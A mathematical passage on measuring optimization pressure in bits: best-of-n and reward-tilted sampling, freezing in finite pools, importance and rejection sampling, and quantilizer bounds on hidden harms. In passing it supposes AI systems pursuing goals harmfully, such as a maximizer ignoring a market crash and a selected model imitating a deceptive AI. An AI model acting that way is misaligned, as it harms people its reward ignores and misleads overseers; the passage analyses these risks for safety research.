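n · p0(x) · F(x)^(n−1)

This is proportional sampling with the percentile rank as the reward and n − 1 as the exponent. The rank of a random draw from p0 is uniform between 0 and 1, so the formula for uniform rewards applies, with β + 1 = n:

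KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,024, this is 8.6 average selection bits. The worst-case measure is 10 bits, because outputs at the top of the ranking become n times as likely. The mean tail score is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n nats, or 10.8 bits. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1/1,024 is somewhat more selective, with 10 average selection bits and 11.44 mean tail bits. The difference arises because about 37% of batches of 1,024 contain no output from the top 1/1,024.

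*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training a model to imitate best-of-n, derives the best-of-n distribution with an extra factor that handles ties. It shows that best-of-n solves the KL-penalized problem for the reward ln F(x), with a penalty weight of 1/(n − 1). This logarithm is steep at the bottom of the ranking and flatter at the top. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median raises this reward by 3.9 nats, while moving from the median to the top raises it by only 0.69. Best-of-n therefore does more to avoid bad outputs than to single out excellent ones. It also ignores the scale of the raw reward, so replacing R with its square has no effect.

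Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that best-of-n exactly matches an exponential tilt of the raw reward only when that reward has a maximum and the distance below it follows an exponential distribution. They also find that the per-token difference between the two methods becomes small as outputs grow longer, if n grows exponentially with length and the reward is a sum over neighboring tokens. For a vocabulary of d equally likely outputs with evenly spaced ranks, a tilt by log-rank differs from best-of-n by about n/(8(n − 2)d²) nats, which is less than a millionth of a nat when n = 10 and d = 1,000.

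Many papers give the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence of best-of-n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is only an upper bound when the same output can come up more than once. In the paper's counterexample, which has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula gives 8.6 bits at n = 1,024 and keeps rising with n. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. At n = 1,024, this guarantees an error below 0.01 nats if no output is more likely than about one in 210 million. Long texts can easily meet this condition, but answers to multiple-choice questions cannot.

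Developers can also underestimate the total divergence if they repeat the selection, reset the reference model after every round, and add up the results. The best of 32 draws, each of which is already the best of 32, is the best of 1,024, and Sessa and colleagues use this fact to train in rounds. Each round's divergence from its own starting model is 3.6 bits, so two rounds add up to 7.2 bits, but the divergence from the original model is 8.6 bits.

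### Normally distributed log-reward

Log-rewards that add up many small contributions tend toward a normal distribution. Let r have standard deviation σ under the reference. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(β·r) moves it up by βσ² and leaves its width unchanged. The variance of r is then σ² at every β, and adding up the growth rate gives

KL(pβ‖p0) = β²σ²/2 nats = 0.72·β²σ² bits

The number of bits depends only on the product βσ, which is also the number of standard deviations by which the sampler's average reward moves. A βσ of 1 gives 0.72 bits, 3 gives 6.5 bits and 5 gives 18 bits. When βσ is 5, an output at the new average has 21.7 tail bits, because a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million draws. OpenAI reported 10 nats as typical before true performance began to drop, which would correspond to a βσ of about 4.5 if the reward were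 normal.

When the reward is normally distributed, doubling β quadruples the bits, whereas with a uniform reward it adds only one. Longer outputs have a milder effect, because doubling the number of independent parts that sum to r only doubles the bits. With 100 parts, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, σ = 5, so β = 1 gives 18 bits. With 200 parts, the same β gives 36.

The average of r rises by βσ², which equals σ·√(2·KL). Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a general formula for this gain, which is the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions, divided by β. They present it as a replacement for the square-root rule, which they describe as an upper bound that no method can achieve. But the gain does reach that bound when r is normally distributed, with 2σ² as the constant under the root, because the two divergences are then equal. Other distributions of r need the general formula.

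### Power-law rewards

Some rewards have no practical ceiling and produce occasional enormous values. In the simplest version, R is at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds t is t^(−α). The number α is the tail index, and a smaller α means more extreme values. The average of R^β is

Z(β) = α / (α − β)

as long as β is below α. The sampler's draws again follow a power law, with the smaller tail index α − β, so each increase in β makes extreme rewards more common. The average of ln R over the draws is 1/(α − β), and the recipe gives

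KL(pβ‖p0) = ln(1 − β/α) + (β/α) / (1 − β/α)

in nats. Here the bits depend only on the ratio β/α: 0.44 bits at a ratio of 0.5, 9.7 at 0.9 and 136 at 0.99. With α = 3, a β of 1.5 hardly selects at all, and the small step from 2.7 to 2.97 adds more than 126 bits. At β = 3 the average of R^β is infinite, and no such sampler exists. If α is 1 or less, even plain proportional sampling is impossible on this reference.

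Power-law rewards attain the lower bound T − 1 − ln T from the comparison of measures, where T is the mean tail score in nats. For a power law, T = 1/(1 − β/α), and substituting this into the bound gives exactly the divergence above. No other continuous reward can therefore have more tail bits on average for the same average selection bits. At β/α = 0.9, the sampler's draws average 14.4 tail bits and 9.7 selection bits.

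| Reward under the reference | Average selection bits | Example | Effect of raising β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, R = 0 or 1, success rate s | −log2 s for every β > 0 | 3.32 at s = 10% | None |
| Pass/fail, exponential tilt of r = 0 or 1 | Divergence between two coins | 2.54 for 10% to 90% (β = 4.39) | Approaches −log2 s |
| R uniform between 0 and 1 | log2(β + 1) − 1.44·β/(β + 1) | 8.6 at β = 1,023 | About one bit per doubling |
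| Normal log-reward, standard deviation σ | 0.72·β²σ² | 18 at βσ = 5 | Four times the bits per doubling |
| Power law with tail index α | 1.44 × [ln(1 − β/α) + (β/α)/(1 − β/α)] | 0.44, 9.7 and 136 at β/α = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 | Infinite as β approaches α |

### Finite pools and freezing

The normal and power-law formulas assume that the reference can always produce a better output, which is not true of a pool of N objects. With a uniform reference, the average selection bits equal log2 N minus the sampler's entropy in bits, so they cannot exceed log2 N, which is 19.9 for a million objects.

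For normal log-rewards, the smooth formula reaches this ceiling when β²σ²/2 = ln N, or

βσ = √(2 ln N)

For a million objects, this threshold is βσ ≈ 5.3. Below it, the sampler mostly draws objects about βσ standard deviations above the mean, and the pool contains plenty of them. The best of a million normal values is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, so above the threshold the sampler has no higher objects to draw and mostly draws the few at the top.

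Physicists know this change as the freezing transition of the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced in 1980 as a simple, solvable version of a spin glass, a type of disordered magnet. Each configuration of the magnet has an independent, normally distributed energy, and low energy corresponds to high reward. *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices* (2026) explains that a massive number of configurations with typical energies matter above the critical temperature, while a small number with extreme energies matter below it. *Generalizations of Parisi's replica symmetry breaking and overlaps in random energy models* (Derrida and Mottishaw, 2024) gives the logarithm of the total weight on each side of the transition. It has a term that grows with β² before freezing and is proportional to β afterward. Putting these two expressions into the recipe gives bits that grow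 with β² up to log2 N and then stop. The change is sharp only for enormous pools, and is gradual with a million objects.

The location of the transition depends on how fast an object's weight rises with r compared with how fast the number of objects falls. A small increase in r multiplies the weight by a factor that depends on β, but fewer objects have the higher r. Most draws come from the many objects below the top if the number falls faster, and from the top few if the weight rises faster. For a broad class of distributions, Derrida and Mottishaw give the critical β as the rate at which the number of objects falls, measured at the r where the pool runs out of objects.

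With evenly spaced uniform rewards, sampling concentrates on the best object only at a much higher β. In a pool of a million objects with rewards of 1/1,000,000, 2/1,000,000 and so on up to 1, the best object is only a millionth better than the second best. It gets about 63% of the draws at β = 1 million and 99% at a β of about 4.6 million.

The total weight of a finite pool also becomes an unreliable estimate of the true Z(β) well before freezing. *Limit Theorems for the Alloy-type Random Energy Model* (2018) shows that, for normal log-rewards, the pool's total weight divided by its expected value tends to 1 as the pool grows, provided β is below the critical value. At the critical β the ratio tends to 1/2, because half of the expected weight belongs to objects so extreme that a typical pool has none. The sampling error has a bell-shaped distribution only up to half the critical β. Beyond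 that, the distribution has a heavier tail, so very large errors occur more often.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate selection bits from a batch of samples. Their estimator treats the batch as a pool and computes its exact average selection bits, so a batch of 1,000 samples can never produce an estimate above 10 bits. For normal log-rewards and a million samples, ordinary error bars stop working at a βσ of about 2.6, where the true value is only 5 bits. The fast convergence in their experiments therefore may not hold under much stronger selection.

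### How often two draws coincide

Freezing does not immediately turn the sampler into a maximizer. A useful measure of how far it has gone is the chance that two independent draws return the same object. In a large pool with normal log-rewards, this chance is close to zero before freezing. Writing βc for the critical exponent, Derrida and Mottishaw give its average after freezing as

1 − βc/β

Averaged over many pools, two draws from the same pool pick the same object half the time at twice the critical exponent and 90% of the time at ten times the critical exponent. Single pools vary widely, because the best object may be far ahead in one pool and nearly tied with several others in another. At twice the critical exponent, the formulas of Derrida and Mottishaw give a standard deviation of 0.29 around the average of 0.5.

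Power-law rewards give the same result, with the tail index α as the critical exponent. On an infinite reference, no sampler exists when β is α or more. A finite pool always has a finite total, but when β is above α, a few of the largest terms supply most of it. The average chance that two draws coincide then tends to 1 − α/β as the pool grows. Unlike in the normal case, the critical exponent does not depend on the size of the pool. Derrida and Mottishaw explain the match by a change of variables, which shows that the largest weights of a frozen random energy model have exactly the distribution of heavy-tailed random numbers. Jana (2005), in *Exponential Random Energy Model*, studied the case where the log-reward has exponential tails on both sides and found the transition at β = 1, the value of α in that model.

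The objects' shares of the draws, ranked from largest to smallest, follow the Poisson–Dirichlet distribution. This distribution also determines the sampler's entropy, which is the number of bits still missing. Derrida and Mottishaw give a formula for the average probability that k draws all pick the same object, and its slope at k = 1 yields the average entropy. At β = 2α, the average entropy is exactly 2 bits, so a pool of a million objects gives an average of about 17.9 selection bits. At β = 10α, the average entropy falls to 0.26 bits.

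All of this assumes independent rewards, but similar molecules or similar sentences usually have similar scores. Concetti and Franchini (2026), in *REM universality and Poisson-Dirichlet Gibbs weights for linear random energy*, prove that the same results can hold despite such correlations. In their model, an object is a string of plus and minus signs, and its log-reward is a weighted sum of the signs, so strings that differ in one place have related rewards. They keep a random subset of the strings, exponentially large in the string length. Within this subset, the number of strings with log-rewards just above a high threshold falls exponentially, at some rate λ, as the threshold rises. The top log-rewards are then distributed as if they were independent, and when β is above λ, the ranked shares follow the Poisson–Dirichlet distribution. A batch of samples from a very large space is much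 like such a random subset, so real batches plausibly freeze in a similar way.

### Proportional sampling as a noisy maximum

A reward-proportional draw can also come from an ordinary search for the maximum, if the search first adds the right kind of noise to the scores. The noise has a Gumbel distribution, which one gets by drawing U uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing G = −ln(−ln U). The identity, which *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) states in its general form, is that the object with the largest value of

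β·r(x) + ln p0(x) + G(x)

with fresh, independent noise for every object, is an exact draw from pβ.

To see why, suppose each object has an alarm clock that rings after an exponentially distributed time, at a rate equal to the object's weight p0(x)·exp(β·r(x)). A clock rings first with probability equal to its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the sampler's probability for that object. The ringing time is a standard exponential variable divided by the weight, so its negative logarithm is the log of the weight plus Gumbel noise. The first clock to ring is therefore that of the object with the largest noisy score.

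With a uniform reference, the middle term is the same for every object, so we can drop it and divide the rest by β. The sampler then picks the object with the largest r(x) + G(x)/β, and differs from a maximizer only in the amount of noise. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula for the Gumbel variance, which implies that the noise G(x)/β has a standard deviation of 1.28/β. An object whose r is 1 unit higher than a given rival's beats that rival 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5.

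Winning against one rival is much easier than winning against a crowd, and this explains freezing again. Among M objects, the largest noise is about ln M. A pool with normal log-rewards has roughly N·exp(−z²/2) objects around z standard deviations above the mean, so the best noisy score at that level is about

σz + (ln N − z²/2)/β

This is largest at z = βσ, the level where the sampler concentrates. Once βσ exceeds √(2 ln N), no objects lie at that level, and the best noisy score nearly always belongs to one of the top few objects.

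*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) uses "temperature" in a different sense. It replaces the hard maximum with a smooth approximation so that a neural network can learn through it. Lowering this temperature brings the approximation closer to a single choice, but the choice still comes from the original distribution, so the selection does not become stronger.

Lowering a language model's temperature is not the same as raising β for the whole text, because temperature acts on one token at a time. The formulas above therefore do not convert it into bits. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) varied the temperature of several small models in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*. A model with 70 million parameters had a frozen phase below a temperature of about 0.02, produced sensible text up to about 0.5 and became disordered above that.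 They also found that raising the temperature sometimes made the average output more likely under the original model. This could not happen with an exact tilt of whole outputs by their original probability, because the slope of m(β) is a variance and cannot be negative.

### Heavy tails in the reward and in its logarithm

Whether a sampler exists depends on the tail of r, the quantity in the exponent. A log-normal reward R is heavy-tailed, meaning its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. But its logarithm is normal, so R^β has a finite average at every β, and the bits are 0.72·β²σ². A power-law R has an even heavier tail. Its logarithm has an exponential tail, so the sampler exists for any β below α and for none above it.

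An exponential tilt can fail when r itself has a heavy tail, as happens if a developer puts a heavy-tailed score directly into the tilt. If the chance that r exceeds x shrinks more slowly than exp(−β·x) for every positive β, then exp(β·r) grows faster than the tail shrinks, and its average is infinite. This can happen even when the tail is lighter than a power law. *Probabilistic proofs of large deviation results for sums of semiexponential random variables* (2020) deals with tails of roughly the form exp(−x^(1−ε)), which are only slightly heavier than exponential, and for these too the average is infinite at every positive β. If a score follows a power law with tail index 3, sampling in proportion to its square is possible, but it has no exponential tilt for any positive β, and the KL-penalized objective has no optimum.

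A finite pool, or a cap on the score, makes the normalizer finite again but may leave very little room for moderate selection. Take a million objects whose r follows a power law with tail index 2. The best score is typically about 1,200 and the second best about 770. At β = 0.02, which corresponds to a penalty weight of 50, this gap of 430 makes the best object more than 5,000 times as likely as the runner-up, and it receives over 99.9% of the draws. The same penalty weight would hardly move a model whose rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but here it allows almost the full 19.9 bits possible with a million objects.

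## Theorems on the cost of selection and on limits to harm

Someone who can only draw outputs from the reference and score them needs roughly twice as many draws for each extra bit of selection. The number of bits also limits harm, because a sampler that stays close to p0 cannot often produce what p0 almost never produces. This limit is strong for worst-case bits but surprisingly weak for average bits.

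### Imitating the sampler by reweighting

One can imitate a reward-proportional sampler by importance sampling. Draw n outputs from p0 and give each the weight

ρ(x) = pβ(x) / p0(x) = R(x)^β / Z(β)

The weighted average of any quantity over the batch then estimates its average over the sampler's own draws. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that in a fairly general setting about exp(KL) draws are necessary and sufficient, where KL is the KL divergence in nats. This equals 2 raised to the average number of selection bits, so ten bits require about a thousand draws and twenty bits about a million.

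Let L be the divergence in nats, which is the average of ln ρ over the sampler's draws, and suppose that most of those draws have ρ near e^L. The sampler produces such outputs about e^L times as often as p0 does, so p0 produces one only about once in e^L draws. A batch of far fewer than e^L draws from p0 usually contains none of them, and reweighting the batch cannot add them.

The theorem makes this precise. With n = exp(L + t) draws, the average error in estimating a quantity f is at most

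‖f‖ · ( e^(−t/4) + 2·√P(ln ρ > L + t/2) )

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f over the sampler's draws, and P is a probability over those same draws. With only n = exp(L − t) draws, even the simplest check fails. The average weight in the batch should be 1, but the chance that it reaches 1 − δ is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(ln ρ ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − δ)

These bounds give a sharp cutoff only if ln ρ stays close to L. For a reward-proportional sampler, ln ρ = β·r − ln Z(β), so the standard deviation of ln ρ is β times that of r over the sampler's draws. If an output has many independent parts, L grows in proportion to the number of parts, while the standard deviation grows only as the square root of that number. The cutoff for long outputs of this kind is therefore sharp on a logarithmic scale.

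Chatterjee and Diaconis use coin flips as an example. If the reference is 100 flips of a fair coin and the target is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the target is an exponential tilt of the reference, with the number of heads as the reward and β = 0.85. The divergence is 8.2 nats, or 11.9 bits, which gives about 3,700 draws. The traditional rule, based on the variance of the estimate, gives 2.8 million. With 100 flips, the cutoff is not yet sharp, because the spread of 3.9 nats is a factor of about 50 in either direction. With 10,000 flips, the divergence is 823 nats and the spread is only 39 nats.

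### Where the average is a poor guide

The million plans do not meet the condition. At β = 2 the average selection is 14.7 bits, which suggests a batch of about 26,000 draws. Only one plan in 100,000 is a top plan, so 77% of batches of that size contain none, although 91% of the sampler's draws are top plans. The log-ratio is 16.5 bits for top plans and −3.5 bits for the rest, with almost nothing near the average. For the same reason, the large-system version of the theorem excludes first-order phase transitions, where the average reward jumps at a critical β.

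In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (November 2026), Beh, Flayac and colleagues consider a sequence of problems that may become larger or involve rarer events. They prove that the estimate divided by the true value tends to 1 if and only if ρ/n tends to zero for draws from the target. So n has to be far larger than the ratio of nearly every output the sampler produces, not just a typical one. For the plans at β = 2, this means well over 91,000 draws. For a normal log-reward with βσ = 5, the divergence gives 268,000 draws, but covering the ratios of 97.7% of the sampler's outputs takes 5.9 billion.

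For estimating the probability of a rare event A, the relevant target is the sampler restricted to A. At β = 1, the top ten plans get 0.99% of the draws. The whole sampler has only 0.084 average selection bits, so a handful of reference draws describes it well for most purposes. But estimating that 0.99% takes many times 100,000 draws, because the sampler restricted to the top ten makes each plan 100,000 times as likely as p0 does. Beh and colleagues show that when this probability ratio varies widely within A, the estimate can fail even if the expected number of examples of A in the batch grows without limit.

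Drawing from a better distribution can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. In one of their examples, the event is a normal variable exceeding a very high threshold, which happens with probability p. Direct sampling needs far more than 1/p draws. The best normal distribution to draw from instead has a divergence of only about 0.6 bits, however rare the event becomes, so the number of draws can grow at any rate as the event becomes rarer. However, they conjecture that direct sampling may converge faster once both methods have enough draws to work.

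In practice, it is hard to know whether a batch is large enough. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) gives limits that hold for any finite batch. By these limits, a batch of fewer than 31,000 draws in the normal example with L = 12.5 nats has at least an even chance of either overstating the total weight by 10% or getting L wrong by more than a nat. The same limits apply to the selection bits that Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate from samples.

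Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the usual test, checking that the estimated variance is small, will pass at some batch size unrelated to the problem's difficulty. They suggest using the heaviest draw's share of the total weight instead, averaged over many batches. An average share below 1%, for example, suggests that the batch size is large enough. They also give a counterexample to this second test, and the plans at β = 2 behave the same way. In batches of 500, the average share is 0.7% because 99.5% of batches contain only ordinary plans with equal weights. The test passes even though those batches miss nearly everything the sampler would produce.

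### Exact draws

Rejection sampling produces exact draws from the sampler. Draw x from p0, accept it with probability (R(x)/R_max)^β, where R_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise discard it and try again. The acceptance probability is proportional to R(x)^β, so the accepted outputs follow pβ. Nobody has to know Z(β) to run the procedure, but it determines the cost. The average acceptance probability is Z(β)/R_max^β, so one exact output takes on average

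R_max^β / Z(β) = 2^(worst-case selection bits)

draws. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, give the number that suffices to succeed with probability 1 − δ, which is on the order of this ratio times ln(1/δ). At 10 worst-case bits, a 99% chance of success takes about 4,700 draws.

At β = 1 in the plan example, an exact draw takes 990 draws from the reference, but anyone who can tolerate an error of 1% can return the first draw. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyzes intermediate cases, where the user sets a threshold M below the largest ratio pβ(x)/p0(x). A smaller M requires fewer draws but produces too few of the outputs whose ratio exceeds M. The error depends on the excess, which is the sum of pβ(x) − M·p0(x) over those outputs. If the log-reward is normally distributed, the ratio has no maximum, so rejection sampling has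 to be approximate.

All these sampling requirements apply to blind search, where the only way to find good outputs is to draw and score them. A GFlowNet or a fine-tuned language model uses compute for selection during training, can exploit regularities among the outputs, and afterward produces each output in one pass. The limits on harm apply more broadly because they depend only on the final distribution, not on how the sampler reached it.

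### Taylor's bound on hidden costs

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015 as an alternative to maximizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduced the work, gives the example of a maximizer that is tasked with making money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash, a harm that its reward leaves out.

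Let c(x) be the hidden cost of output x, which is never negative but is otherwise unknown. A quantilizer that draws from the top fraction q makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as p0 does. Multiplying by c(x) and summing over all outputs gives

average of c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · average of c under p0

The expected cost is at most 10 times that of the reference when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01.

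Taylor also proved that the rule is optimal when nothing more is known about the cost. If a designer requires the expected cost to stay within 1/q times the reference's for every possible cost function c, no output can have more than 1/q times its reference probability, because the entire cost might fall on that one output. A quantilizer gets the most reward under this cap by giving the highest-reward outputs as much probability as the cap allows, working down from the top until the probability runs out.

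The bound carries over to any sampler with a largest ratio. For a reward-proportional sampler it becomes

average of c under pβ ≤ ( R_max^β / Z(β) ) · average of c under p0

with equality if only the highest-reward outputs have a cost. The factor is the same as the cost of an exact draw by rejection sampling. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, it is β + 1, so β = 1,023 and a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 both have 10 worst-case bits. The quantilizer gets more reward for them. Its average falls short of the maximum by 1/2,048, against 1/1,025 for the sampler. The sampler has the smaller KL divergence, 8.6 bits against 10, and as a tilt it has the least divergence possible for its average log-reward.

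For an exponential tilt, one can limit the factor before any sampling. Since ln Z(β) is at least β times the average of r under p0, the worst-case bits are at most

1.44 · β · (highest r − average r under p0)

With a top reward 3 units above the average and a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the bound is 43 bits, or a factor of about 10 trillion. The bound therefore guarantees very little at ordinary penalty strengths, although the true factor may be much smaller.

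Taylor's bound uses costs that cannot be negative, so good done by one action cannot offset harm done by another. Suppose that half of all ordinary actions eventually do 1,000 units of unforeseeable harm and the other half do 1,000 units of unforeseeable good. The reference distribution is harmless on average, but its average cost is 500 because the beneficial actions have a cost of zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 could select only the harmful actions without violating the bound.

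Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee, as MIRI acknowledges. Worst-case bits can add up over steps, so the factors multiply. A program that picks each word of a text from the top half of its reference uses one bit per word, but over 1,000 words the factor is 2^1,000, and the program could write almost anything. Quantilizing whole texts at once avoids this, but requires drawing and comparing whole texts.

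### Rare harms under capped and average bits

A harmful event A is a special case of a hidden cost, with c = 1 for outputs in A and c = 0 for all others. If the reference produces A with probability ε, a sampler with W worst-case bits produces it with probability at most 2^W · ε. For example, with ten worst-case bits, an event with a base rate of 2^−40 has probability at most 2^−30, about one in a billion.

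Ten average bits guarantee much less. Let a be the probability of A under the sampler. Recording only whether A occurred discards detail, and this cannot raise a KL divergence. So the sampler's K average selection bits must satisfy

K ≥ a·log2(a/ε) + (1 − a)·log2((1 − a)/(1 − ε))

Since 1 − ε is less than 1, dropping it from the last fraction only makes the right-hand side smaller. The rest rearranges to

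K ≥ a·log2(1/ε) − h(a)

where h(a) = −a·log2 a − (1 − a)·log2(1 − a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. It is never more than 1 bit, so

a ≤ (K + 1) / log2(1/ε)

With K = 10 and ε = 2^−40, the bound is 11/40, or about 28%. Solving the inequality without rounding h(a) up to 1 gives 27.1%, and some samplers reach it. If the outputs in A share one very high reward and all others share one low reward, a sampler with the right exponent puts 27.1% of its draws in A using exactly 10 average bits. If we know only that a sampler uses 10 average bits, guaranteeing that the event's probability stays below one in a million requires a base rate of around 2^−10,000,000.

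The gap arises because the average weights each log-ratio by how often the sampler produces the output. Raising a tiny probability by a factor of 2^38 adds little to the average as long as the event remains a minority of draws. How much harm a given number of average bits permits therefore depends on the tail of the reward. Because the ratio rises with reward, the event that gains the most is the one made up of the highest-reward outputs:

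| Sampler | Average bits | Worst-case bits | Highest possible probability of an event with base rate 2^−40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 1/1,024 | 10 | 10 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Best of 1,024 | 8.6 | 10 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Normal log-reward, βσ = 3.72 | 10 | No limit | 1 in 2,300 |
| Power-law reward, β/α = 0.9 | 9.7 | No limit | 1 in 16 |
| Two reward levels, top level rare | 10 | 38.1 | 27.1% |

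A developer can therefore infer almost nothing about rare catastrophes from the fact that a fine-tuned model is 10 bits from its reference. Capping the reward helps because it makes the largest ratio finite, but the cap must be low enough to keep the factor R_max^β/Z(β) small.

### Outputs with equal reward

Within a level of reward, a reward-proportional sampler changes nothing. If x and y have the same reward, the formula for their odds reduces to

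pβ(x) / pβ(y) = p0(x) / p0(y)

Selecting for reward can also make rare harms common. Suppose that one plan in a million reaches a goal, that all successful plans have the same reward, and that a third of them do serious damage along the way. The reference produces a damaging success about once in 3 million draws. Selecting for success makes every successful plan a million times as likely, damaging or not, so a third of the sampler's outputs are harmful. This can happen even if the sampler has no goals of its own and no model of the world, as long as some harmful plans reach the goal and the reward does not penalize the harm.

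With a uniform reference over plans, the share of harmful outputs at a given reward is the fraction of plans with that reward that are harmful. A plan that people would consider normal has no more weight than a bizarre one, so the sampler is safe only if most of the plans that succeed are safe. Taylor's bound helps little here, because a uniform reference almost never succeeds at anything. There are about 2^475 strings of 100 characters in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. If roughly 2^100 of them are sensible English, selecting for sensible text takes 375 bits, before any selection for plans that work. The bound would then multiply the reference's expected cost by 2^375, which is too large a factor to give a useful limit.

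If the reference is a capable model, selection takes few bits and the limit on harm is informative. A model that succeeds one time in ten needs 3.3 bits of selection to succeed every time, which multiplies any hidden harm by at most ten. But outputs with the same reward keep the proportions they had in the model. If some of its successful outputs come from a deceptive strategy, selecting on success alone doesn't change the ratio of deceptive to honest successes. Much of the danger may therefore already be in the capable model, whereas with a uniform reference most of it comes from the search.

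The proportions of harmful and harmless outputs shift if harm affects the reward. Under an exponential tilt with β = 30, scoring a harmful output 0.1 higher than a harmless one multiplies its relative odds by 20, and scoring it 0.1 lower divides them by 20. The theorems on misspecified reward cover such errors.

A trained network may not keep the reference's proportions among successful outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments that used a pass/fail reward to train simple models, which choose each token based only on the previous one. For all eight random starting models, the share of valid outputs rose toward 100% while the entropy fell toward zero, so the models concentrated on a few valid outputs. The models of this type that best covered the ideal distribution produced only 43% valid outputs on average. When training collapses like this, the reference's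 ratio of harmful to harmless successes no longer predicts the trained model's ratio, which could be higher or lower.

### Quantilizing a generative model

A language model trained on human text seems like a natural reference distribution for a quantilizer. Adam Jermyn examined this idea in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* and was doubtful. In this method, one prompts the model to describe how a good person would carry out a task, samples 1/q answers and returns the best one. With q near 1, the result is about as safe and as capable as a random good person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve open problems in quantum chemistry.

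With a small q, the answers become more powerful because they are less typical of the reference distribution. The model may imitate a biologist more capable than any alive today, or an ordinary biologist having the best insight of a lifetime. It may also imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Jermyn concluded that quantilizing adds danger to the extent that it adds power. It also takes many samples, since 1/q samples yield only log2(1/q) bits. Ten bits take about 1,000 samples and twenty take about a million, and Jermyn expected larger models with more training to be more efficient.

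Taylor's paper describes a variant of quantilizing meant to avoid this trade-off in tasks with a targeted impact. Jermyn could not see how the variant's algorithm differed from ordinary quantilizing and asked readers to explain.

One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. They were not meant to make generative models safer. The commenter considered the statistical trade-off fairly unimportant compared with the risk that the training distribution is unsafe, and suggested training a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid repeated sampling. Sessa and colleagues' method for imitating best-of-n does essentially this, so the objection about repeated sampling is now much weaker. The safety objection remains, because a model that perfectly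 imitates the selected outputs has the same worst-case bits as the selection.

Ten bits can also make a large difference. They are enough for a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts to usually succeed, provided that the reward can recognize a solution. Jermyn's complaint applies better to tasks that the model would solve once in a trillion attempts.

Taylor's bound holds even when the hidden cost has no upper limit, as long as the average cost under the reference is finite. The bound helps only if that average is also small, so a possible catastrophe would ruin it if its cost were too large for its rarity to offset. Another commenter therefore slightly overstated the problem by saying that the guarantee disappears without an upper limit. Jermyn agreed with the commenter and doubted that useful limits exist.

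A third suggestion was to train on data that includes rewards, ask the model for outputs in the top 5%, and feed those outputs back as new training data, so that the standard for the top 5% gradually rises. Jermyn thought this somewhat better than asking directly for superhuman work, but saw no reason why gradual improvement from an average human could not lead to a dangerous model. The arithmetic supports this worry, since ten rounds of keeping the top 5% come to 43 worst-case bits relative to the original model, which makes the factor on hidden costs about 10 trillion.

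Prompting may use up bits before selection by reward begins. Ryan Carey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, treats a prompted language model as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt. That probability is tiny for a long prompt, so any guarantee relative to human text in general is very weak. One can instead count bits from the prompted model, but then that model has to be trustworthy, and the safety of ordinary human writing is no evidence that it is.

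### Matching the selection to the reliability of the reward

A designer can use Taylor's theorem to calculate q only if they know the acceptable cost and the reference's average cost, and nobody knows either number. Jeremy Gillen proposed choosing the amount of selection based on how accurately the reward predicts true value on ordinary outputs, which can be measured.

The simplest version assumes that the reward overestimates true value by k on average under p0. The overestimate then acts as the hidden cost, and after quantilizing it averages at most k/q. So

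average true value ≥ average reward − k/q

If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the average reward of the top fraction q is 1 − q/2, and the guaranteed value is highest at q = √(2k). For k = 0.01, the best q is 0.14, or 2.8 bits of selection, and the guaranteed value is 0.86. For k = 0.001, the best q is 0.045, or 4.5 bits, and the guaranteed value is 0.96. Selecting harder than the best q lowers the guaranteed value, though not necessarily the actual result. Cutting the error a hundredfold raises the best amount of selection by only 3.3 bits. This growth is logarithmic, like the growth Aouad and colleagues found for the number of preference comparisons.

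Gillen's version replaces the single reward with a probability distribution over possible true values for each output. Its reliability is measured by B, an upper bound on how badly this distribution predicts the true values, on average over the reference p0. Any sampler that reweights p0 has an effective q, equal to the average weight divided by the largest weight, or 2 to the power of minus the worst-case bits. By Taylor's argument, the prediction error under the sampler is at most B/q, once a constant is added to keep the error from being negative. Gillen then picks the sampler that has the highest value under the least favorable true values this limit allows.

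If the limit is on the average absolute error, the best sampler is always a quantilizer. With Gillen's limit, the best sampler sometimes leaves out not only the bottom of the ranking but also the very top, where the estimates are too uncertain to trust. A reward-proportional sampler instead favors the top outputs most, however uncertain their scores.

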